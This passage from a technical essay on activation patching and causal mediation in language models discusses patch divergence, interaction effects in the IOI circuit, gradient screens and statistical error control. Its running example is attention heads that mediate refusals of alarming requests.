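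Some harmful divergence does not show up in the original experiment. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value and a third class, C. With the patch, the network switches from A to C when the context value rises above 0.75. With the natural states, it switches only above 1.25. An experimenter who tested the patch only at context values below 0.75 would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that could affect the output.

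### Natural alone, but not together

Grant and colleagues give another example that bears directly on mediation. A network computes

$$y=h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4$$

and decides by the sign of $y$. In natural states $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. One input gives $(1,1,1,1)$ and $y=1$, and another gives $(3,3,-1,-1)$ and $y=-1$. Patching only $h_2$ from the second state into the first gives $(1,3,1,1)$ and $y=-1$. The decision switches to that of the second input, as if $h_2$ carried the difference between them.

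$h_2$ naturally takes the value 3, but never when $h_1$ is 1. By the definition in terms of $Y(1,M(0))$, there is an indirect effect through $h_2$, and an opposite effect through $h_1$ cancels it. The patch measures the effect through $h_2$ correctly, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network's ordinary decisions depend on $h_2$. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together leaves $y$ at 1. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but activations that always vary together are common.

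A paired swap in a language model creates the same kind of mixture. If several heads respond to the alarming word, swapping one of them makes that head's output match the neutral word while all the others match the alarming one. There may be no prompt that produces this combination. The definition of $Y(1,M(0))$ requires the mixture, so better patching software cannot remove it.

Checking the inserted value by itself will not reveal the problem. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for models that score answers, follows Grant and colleagues by measuring a patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from natural ones,

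$$d=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the natural mean and covariance. A value copied whole from another natural run will usually pass such a check. The check should cover the patched activation together with the others at the same position. In a constructed example, two activations have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. If both are 2, $d$ is 2.0. If a patch changes one of them to −2, each value is still only two standard deviations from its mean, but $d$ is 12.6.

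The library labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. This rule is too simple for mediation, because patching a true mediator should have a large effect. A distant patch with a large effect needs further tests, such as patching correlated activations together.

The rest of the run can also change the size of an effect. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether a head that adds 0.5 to a logit difference still does so after an upstream head changes. They compared single and joint patching in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, the predicted interaction between the two sites was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both. They propose measuring the head's effect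 again with the upstream head changed, which requires two more interventions.

### Keeping patched states closer to natural ones

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they find natural states that have the combination of variables the patch is meant to create, and average them into a target $h_{CL}$. The penalty on the patched state $\hat h$ is

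$$\tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{CL}\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL}).$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty applied only to the causal coordinates reduced the earth mover's distance along them from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs on artificial data, alignments with less divergence worked better on classes they had not been trained on ($R^2=0.73$). Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

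The remedy needs natural examples of the desired combination. For $Y(1,M(0))$, these are treated prompts whose activations look untreated. Inverse odds weighting relies on the same prompts, so the remedy is least available where overlap is poor. If a few hundred such prompts exist, an experimenter can compare their refusal rate with the rate in patched runs on similar requests. A large difference would point to either confounding among the natural prompts or harmful divergence in the patched runs.

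### Versions of the prompt edit

The change to the prompt can also have several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the medical example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop within weeks and mothers who continue for months, with or without other food, at the breast or with a bottle. Similarly, "making the request sound alarming" could change the request's length, tone and topic together, and a model might respond to any of them.

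An exact edit, such as appending "poison" instead of a neutral word, removes this ambiguity, but the result applies only to that word. A study with several words estimates an average effect that depends on how often each word is used. Suppose half of the requests get "poison", which raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points entirely through head A, and the other half get "exploit", which raises it by 24 points entirely through head B. The average total effect is 32 points, of which 20 pass through head A and 12 through head B. Neither word acts through both heads, but a reader who sees only the average could conclude that alarming words usually do. The researcher should therefore report the results for each word before averaging them.

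The neutral word also has versions. Two neutral words might both leave the refusal rate at 4% but produce different activations. They would then be interchangeable for the total effect but not for the indirect effect, because $M(0)$ depends on which word the prompt contains. Control words in a mediation study must therefore be equivalent for the mediator as well as the outcome.

To separate tone from topic, a researcher can write four versions of each request, with a calm and an alarming wording for both a harmless topic and a sensitive one. Comparing the two wordings within a topic shows the effect of tone. If that effect differs between topics, a single number can't describe it for both.

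### Stating an intervention precisely

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state the replacement value, the outcome measure or the reference distribution explicitly, although the results depend on them. The checklist below covers these and the other choices that define an intervention, with made-up entries for the running example.

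| What to state | Running example |
|---|---|
| Input edit | One of ten listed words at the end of each request, with 100 requests per word; the control is a listed neutral word with the same number of tokens |
| Site | Output of head 5 in layer 12 at the last prompt token, before the network adds it to the residual stream |
| New value | Output of the same head at the same position in the matched run with the neutral word |
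| Reference set, for a mean or random draw | None in the main analysis; the 1,000 prompts with neutral words in the mean-ablation check |
| Vector and strength, for steering | None |
| SAE, latent, direction and treatment of the error | None |
| Duration | While the model processes the prompt; the answer's tokens can attend to the patched states |
| Rest of the network | Upstream activations keep their values with the alarming word, and the network recomputes everything downstream |
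| Outcome and effect | Share of refusals among five answers per prompt; $E[Y(1)]-E[Y(1,M(0))]$ in percentage points |
| Software check | Patching the head with its own value changes nothing |
| Divergence check | Joint Mahalanobis distance of all head outputs in layer 12, compared with unpatched runs with the alarming word |
| Sensitivity | Results for each word, for mean ablation, and for a joint patch with the most correlated heads |
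| Main assumption | The patch does not act through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs |

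## Checking the selected activations by intervening on the model

A test on ordinary runs produces a list of heads, latents or directions that may carry the alarming word's effect. To check the list, a researcher patches those activations and sees whether refusals fall by about as much as the test estimated.

### Selecting on some prompts and patching on others

The researcher divides the requests into two sets, keeping all versions of a request in the same set, and applies the statistical test to one set to select candidate activations. On the other set, the researcher runs each request with the word, replaces each candidate's value with the one from the matched run with the neutral word, and records the change in the refusal rate.

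Using separate sets of prompts for selection and testing matters because selection tends to pick heads whose effects were overestimated by chance. Suppose none of 144 heads affects refusal and each estimated effect has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The largest estimate will be about 5 points on average, but the same head's estimate on new prompts will average zero.

For GPT-2 small and its 144 attention heads, the table gives the cost of several kinds of check on 1,000 prompt pairs.

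| Step | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Record the activations with and without the word | 2,000 |
| Patch each of the 144 heads once per pair | 144,000 more |
| Patch every combination of two heads | about 10.3 million more |
| Patch each of 32,768 SAE latents | about 32.8 million more |

In a model this small, patching every head is practical, so a statistical screen saves little computation. It saves more when the model is larger or there are more candidates. Patching can also require fewer prompts, because it compares responses to the same request with and without the patch. Suppose swapping a head turns 5% of responses from refusals into answers and changes no others. With 200 pairs, the estimated effect has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. In the earlier example of an on-off activation, the weighted estimate from 1,000 treated prompts had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage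 points.

Patching only the selected heads can expose false positives but not missed mediators. The researcher should therefore also patch a random sample of the heads that the test did not select. If the test selects 10 of 144 heads, and 3 of 30 randomly chosen others affect refusal when patched, the test has probably missed about 13 in total.

### Activation data do not determine an intervention's effect

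Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs from ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine what an intervention would do. Let $H$ be the activations, $F(H)$ the model's output, such as the log probability of an answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the edit. The gradient $\nabla F$ lists how fast the output changes with each activation. To a first approximation, the average effect of the edit is

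$$\alpha=E\left[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\right].$$

The activations in a dataset differ from one another only in certain directions. If $\zeta$ is a vector at right angles to all of these directions, adding $\zeta^\top(x-x_1)$ to $F(x)$, where $x_1$ is one of the observed states, leaves the output unchanged for every observed state. But it changes the effect of the average edit $\bar u$ by $\bar u^\top\zeta$. So unless $\bar u$ is a combination of the observed directions, its effect could be any number, positive or negative.

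In a constructed example, two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are equal on every prompt, so the data fit a refusal score of $h_1$, $h_2$ or $5h_1-4h_2$ equally well. Raising $h_1$ by 1 while holding $h_2$ fixed would change the score by 1, 0 or 5, respectively.

The result applies to correlations, rank tests and regression coefficients, and therefore to mediation tests on ordinary runs. These tests support a causal conclusion only under assumptions such as no unmeasured confounding. The study is an extreme case because each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions. With more prompts than activations, the observed directions can span the whole space, in which case this construction no longer works. Even then, two nonlinear functions can agree at every observed state but have different slopes there.

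Guo and colleagues also give an exact formula for the three-part gap described earlier. If $\rho$ is the change that a regression predicts for an edit, then

$$\rho-\alpha=s+c-e.$$

The term $s$ reflects curvature in the model's response, and $c$ is the omitted-variable term. If the score in the example equals $h_2$, regressing it on $h_1$ gives a slope of 1, even though editing $h_1$ doesn't change the score. In this case, $c$ accounts for the whole error.

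The term $e$ is the covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it. Suppose a latent is active on 10% of prompts, always at strength 5, and the output's gradient with respect to it is 0.2 on those prompts and 0 on the rest. Setting the latent to zero changes the output by $-1$ on 10% of prompts, or $-0.1$ on average. Multiplying the average edit ($-0.5$) by the average gradient (0.02) gives only $-0.01$. For steering, $e$ is zero because every prompt gets the same edit.

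### Regression and gradient predictions compared

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on their four pairs of models and SAEs, using eleven tasks that included naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They set single latents to zero on prompts held out from selection, and checked whether each prediction had the same sign as the real change in the answer's log probability.

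| Model | Combinations of prompt and latent | Gradient has the right sign | Regression has the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% |

The regression looks worse than guessing because it often predicted no change, which counts as wrong. It used only the activation at the final position, where many latents were inactive. The researchers later used activations averaged over all positions, which nearly always gave a nonzero prediction. The predicted sign still differed from the gradient's for 34% to 54% of latents on the GPT-2 and Gemma models, and for about 16% of only 23 latents on Llama. The averaged regressions also typically overstated the effect by a factor of 3 to 18.

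The FDR guarantee for a list of mediators concerns associations. If the FDR is 10%, about 10% of the selected latents lack the association that the method tests for, but a much larger share might have no effect when a researcher edits them.

A regression on a single latent is a poor substitute for methods such as CHIMA, which account for the other candidates. FDFI, another method in the study, is a closer comparison because it allows for dependence among latents. Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten latents per task, then set them all to zero on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or regression coefficient. Their effects were also larger than those of the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but were smaller on average on Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence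 interval for the overall difference included zero. Methods that adjust for correlated latents may therefore do nearly as well as gradients. The researchers planned this comparison after seeing their main results and included no mediation tests in it.

### Gradients as a cheap screen

For a paired swap, the gradient predicts a change in the output of

$$\big(M(0)-M(1)\big)^\top\nabla_M Y,$$

with the gradient taken from the run with the word. One backward pass through the network gives this prediction for every head at once. A backward pass costs about as much as two ordinary runs, so screening all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs costs the equivalent of about 4,000 runs, including the recording. Patching them all brings the total to 146,000.

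The gradient's prediction is reliable only for small changes. Guo and colleagues used the gradient to predict which latent would have the strongest response to steering in 28 comparisons. Guessing would be right in about three. The prediction was right in all 28 when the step was one standard deviation, in 16 when it was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, and in 5 when it was five times that activation.

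Gradient estimates can also be wrong when the probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose the log odds of refusal are 6, a probability of 99.8%, and swapping a head lowers them to $-2$, or 12%. The gradient of the probability at the starting point is so small that it predicts a drop of only 2 percentage points, but the real drop is 88. Using the log odds as the outcome avoids this problem, but later layers can saturate too.

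A gradient also requires an outcome that varies smoothly with the activations, such as the log probability of a fixed refusal sentence. A judge's yes-or-no label for a sampled response doesn't vary smoothly, but mediation tests can use it directly, so they are most likely to add information to a gradient screen when responses are long.

### An effect that depends on the rest of the network

Much of the detailed evidence on patching comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a key to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers traced this ability in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 heads that work together. Some heads detect the repeated name. S-Inhibition heads use that information to turn the "name mover" heads away from it, and the name movers copy the other name to the output.

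Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched these heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. The treated prompt repeats a name and the untreated one has three different names, and the outcome is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. They show that the indirect effect has two parts:

$$\underbrace{Y(1)-Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{indirect}}=\underbrace{Y(0,M(1))-Y(0)}_{\text{pure}}+\text{interaction}.$$

The pure part is the effect of the reverse patch. The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

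| Head | Role | Pure part | Interaction | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by its pure part and twelfth by its indirect effect. L9H6 ranks second by its pure part but 142nd by its indirect effect. Replacing L9H6's activation in the ordinary run makes the model favour the correct name more strongly, so a researcher who patched only in that direction might conclude that this name mover hurts performance on the task. L5H5 has almost no effect in the reverse direction because the untreated prompt has no repetition for the rest of the circuit to act on.

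The paper proves that the interaction equals $\delta_M^\top\bar H\delta_B$, where $\delta_M$ is the change that the edit makes to the component, $\delta_B$ is the change it makes to the routes around the component, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the later computation. A small edit therefore tends to produce a small interaction. In a task on singular and plural verbs, where the prompts differed by one word, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. For IOI with three different names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The lowest correlation was 0.10, in GPT-2 XL, for the task of completing a range of years with a later year.

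Adding one alarming word is a small edit to the text but can change the activations a lot. A yes-or-no outcome also creates interactions. Suppose the log odds of refusal are $-3$ without the word, and two heads each add 2 when the word is present. The heads do not interact on the log odds scale, but on the probability scale each head has an indirect effect of 46 percentage points, of which only 22 are the pure part.

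### Backup heads and group knockouts

The IOI circuit also contains backup heads, which can take over when a researcher disables the name movers. Single-head patching ranks several of these backup heads low. The interaction in the formula above does not reliably identify them either, because it combines a head's dependence on all other parts of the network into one number.

To find out which heads compensate for the name movers, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched heads together with the name movers. Three supposed backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, had negative interactions, but their effects hardly changed when the name movers were patched too. L10H2 had a small interaction of −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

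Interactions between heads also affect the results for whole groups. Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but patching only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. Patching only the circuit heads had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched.

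The selected heads can therefore account for more than 100% of the effect of all heads, and here they account for 129%. Adding up single-head effects doesn't solve this, because the joint effect also includes an interaction for every subset of two or more heads. For 26 heads, there are about 67 million interactions. Patching all the selected heads at once measures their joint effect without separating the interactions.

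In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) hold some downstream components at their original values during the patch so that backups cannot take over. With ordinary patching, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14. With downstream components held fixed, the main ones scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The paper's search method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads to patch, and the computation it needs does not grow with the number of candidates. On five tasks in three models, removing the sets it found damaged the chosen task more than removing those found by gradient-based methods, and it performed at least as well as exact single-head patching.

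However, holding other components fixed changes which effect is measured. In $Y(1,M(0))$, everything downstream of $M$ can respond to the patch, including the backups. Holding the other components fixed helps find the heads that carry the effect in ordinary runs, while the ordinary patch shows what would happen if only those heads behaved as they do without the word.

### Mechanisms that single patches cannot tell apart

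Even a complete set of single-head patches leaves some questions open. Kadu and colleagues consider two sites, A and B, where A's output $a$ influences B's output $b$ by the rule $b=ma+c$. Patching A moves both outputs along this line. Patching B changes $b$ while $a$ stays at its original value $a_0$. Single patches therefore reach only two lines, and the expression

$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero on both of them. A researcher could add any multiple of it to a proposed mechanism without changing a single prediction for these experiments, but the prediction for patching A and B together would change.

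The number of undetectable terms grows quickly with the number of sites, $k$. A cubic polynomial in $k$ variables has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients, but single patches on straight lines can determine only $1+3k$ combinations of them. This leaves 3 of 10 dimensions undetermined with two sites (30.0%) and 40 of 56 with five (71.4%).

Trained networks are not exactly linear, and in all 185 runs that Kadu and colleagues analysed, single patching gave at least some evidence of every cubic term. That evidence was often weak, and joint patching made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible in 171 runs. The researchers had inspected these runs before they chose the analysis, and many of the runs share prompts, so the count doesn't estimate how common the problem is elsewhere.

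Visibility also does not show that an interaction exists. To measure one directly, Kadu and colleagues changed an S-Inhibition head's output to $u$ and a name mover's output to $v$, separately and together. With 0 for an unchanged output, they calculated

$$T=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0),$$

which is zero if the name mover's effect stays the same after the other head changes. In the median of 31 runs, the typical size of $T$ was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect. The largest value within a run was higher, with a median of 17.4%.

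A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small $T$ in all eight sentence templates. It also included a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, but most of those heads' values were too close to numerical noise. The preregistered rule required every criterion to be met, so the researchers still describe the result as exploratory.

This small interaction is consistent with the large one for L9H9. Kadu and colleagues changed one upstream head and forced the name mover's output, whereas Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues compared two contexts in which everything else in the network differed. S-Inhibition heads are also thought to work mainly by changing what the name movers attend to, and forcing the output excludes that effect.

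### What patching can serve as a reference for

A paired swap of a specified set of activations produces $Y(1,M(0))$ by definition, so it is the right reference for that set's joint indirect effect. If a statistical estimate of the effect differs from the swap's result by more than sampling error, the estimate is wrong.

There is no equally good reference for which heads matter, because the answer depends on the direction of the patch, whether backup heads can respond, and which other heads the researcher changes at the same time. Patching can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. A test that selects L9H6 is therefore not necessarily wrong, even though single-head patching ranks that head near the bottom.

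Statistical methods also differ in which intervention they correspond to:

| Statistical estimate | Matching intervention on the run with the word |
|---|---|
| Inverse odds weighting on one head | Swap that head and let everything downstream respond |
| Inverse odds weighting on a set of heads | Swap the whole set at once |
| Inverse odds weighting on a few directions | Swap only the part of the activation along those directions |
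| Regression on all candidate heads together | Swap one head and hold the other candidates at their values with the word |

The last row matters when the candidates come from several layers. The coefficient $\beta_j$ describes the effect of changing one head while the other candidates stay fixed. An ordinary patch also lets later candidates change, so it measures a different effect.

### Statistical errors in patching experiments

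Patching results need error control too. For a yes-or-no outcome, each pair gives a change of −1, 0 or 1. Suppose swapping a head on 500 requests removes 40 refusals and creates 10 new ones. The refusal rate falls by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 8.7. If the swap had no average effect, the 50 changes would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would have a probability of about 0.00002.

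The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so testing 144 heads lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00035. This example would still pass. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a permutation test to limit the chance of even one false positive among the attention heads it patches. With enough prompts, even tiny effects become statistically significant, so the researcher should decide beforehand how large an effect must be to count.

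Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to bring formal tests to this field in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it leaves performance unrelated to the original model's, and whether every connection in it is necessary. For the last, they compared the effect of removing each connection with that of removing irrelevant ones added at random, and applied the Bonferroni correction.

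Two circuits built by hand into small models passed all three tests. The IOI circuit and the circuit for comparing years passed none, although both were much closer to the full model's behaviour than random circuits of the same size. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and half of those in the year-comparison circuit could be removed with little loss. For the first two questions, a pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the test fails to detect a difference, and the researchers did not measure how often this happens because there is too little data.

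Researchers often watch the results as they come in and stop when the effect looks clear, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. The user first specifies a score between 0 and 1 and the populations of prompts and interventions over which to average it. The simplest version of the interval after $n$ results is the average plus or minus

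$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate. This is safe but very wide. In the example with 500 requests, after rescaling the changes to lie between 0 and 1, it would allow an error of 26 percentage points in either direction.

A narrower version works like a series of bets against each possible value $m$ of the true average. The starting capital is 1, and after $n$ results it is

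$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\big),$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is correct, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval contains every $m$ for which it has stayed below 20, and it narrows quickly when the results vary little.

Asiaee tested this on parts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the lost logit difference recovered by restoring the selected heads. For 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 runs to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,875. The test used the reverse patch, so it does not show how much performance would fall if those heads were swapped out of an ordinary run.

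The score also sets negative recoveries to 0% and recoveries above 100% to 100%. A component that restores half of the lost difference on half of the prompts and increases the loss by the same amount on the rest has an average effect of zero but a score of 0.25. A mediation study should keep the negative values and rescale the whole range. It should also treat related prompts as one unit, because the method assumes independent draws.

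Asiaee uses the Bonferroni correction when searching over many components and leaves FDR control to future work. The method guarantees a level of accuracy in estimating a chosen effect, but it does not show whether that effect is the right one to study.

### A fair trial of the microbiome tests

A trial should begin with transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from short programs, because researchers know what each component does. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined 129 such programs from InterpBench, a collection for testing interpretability methods, and in 99 of them found no interaction for any mediator or pair of inputs. The compiler keeps each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so effects usually add up. Regression methods that assume additive effects will therefore look better on these programs than on trained models. The trial should report the other 30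 programs separately and then move to the IOI circuit and a chat model that refuses requests.

The IOI task needs a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the correct name has a higher logit than the repeated one. The published circuit is a useful guide to the heads' roles, but the researcher should measure every head's effect again for this outcome and this pair of prompts. The results of those 144,000 patched runs also serve as the reference for every method in the trial.

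To measure false positives in a trained model, the researcher needs activations that certainly carry no effect. Two kinds are easy to create:

- **No link to the outcome.** Let the network compute a head's output and record it, but add the head's average output to the residual stream instead. The recorded values still respond to the word and still vary with the topic, but they cannot influence the answer.
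- **No link from the treatment.** Record activations at positions before the alarming word. They can affect refusal, but the word cannot change them, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

These cases test whether a method handles the composite null hypothesis and confounding by topic. For HT-MMIOW, the trial should compare the original shuffle with the version that shuffles only outcomes among treated prompts.

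Every method should get the same amount of computation, including what it uses for recording and patching. The alternatives should include gradients, JuntaLearner, patching on fewer prompts, and a random choice of heads. All the methods should also use the same replacement values. Kadu and colleagues found that 105 of their 185 runs seemed to reveal a weakness of joint patching when the two kinds of experiment covered different ranges of values. After they matched the ranges, only 9 did.

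The trial should then measure:

| Property | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| False positives | Share of the activations without an effect that the method selects |
| Power | Share of the heads with a patched effect of at least 2 points that it selects |
| Accuracy | Estimated effect minus the effect of the matching intervention, in percentage points |
| Intervals | How often the 95% interval contains the patched effect |
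| Overlap | Effective sample size and balance after weighting |
| Usefulness | Fall in the refusal rate on new prompts when the researcher swaps the whole selected set |
| Specificity | Damage to unrelated tasks from the same swap |

*Slaying the Hydra* combines the last two. Its "kill" score is the effect of patching the selected set divided by the effect of patching all candidates, and its "net" score is the kill score minus the average damage to other tasks. A set with a kill score of 0.9 on refusal and an average damage of 0.6 to other tasks has a net score of only 0.3, which suggests that the set contains general-purpose heads.

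After recording 10,000 pairs, which takes 20,000 runs, a researcher can draw hundreds of random samples of 500 and apply each test to every sample without running the model again. The trial should also vary the strength of the edit, from a mild word to an extreme one, to find where poor overlap makes weighting fail.

Before starting, the researcher should write down what would count as success. A reasonable standard is that the heads a test selects reduce refusals on new prompts at least as much as those a gradient screen selects with equal computation, and that the test's false positive rate is no higher than stated. The comparison should cover both a first-token outcome, for which gradients are available, and a judge's labels of whole responses, for which the gradient screen needs a substitute.
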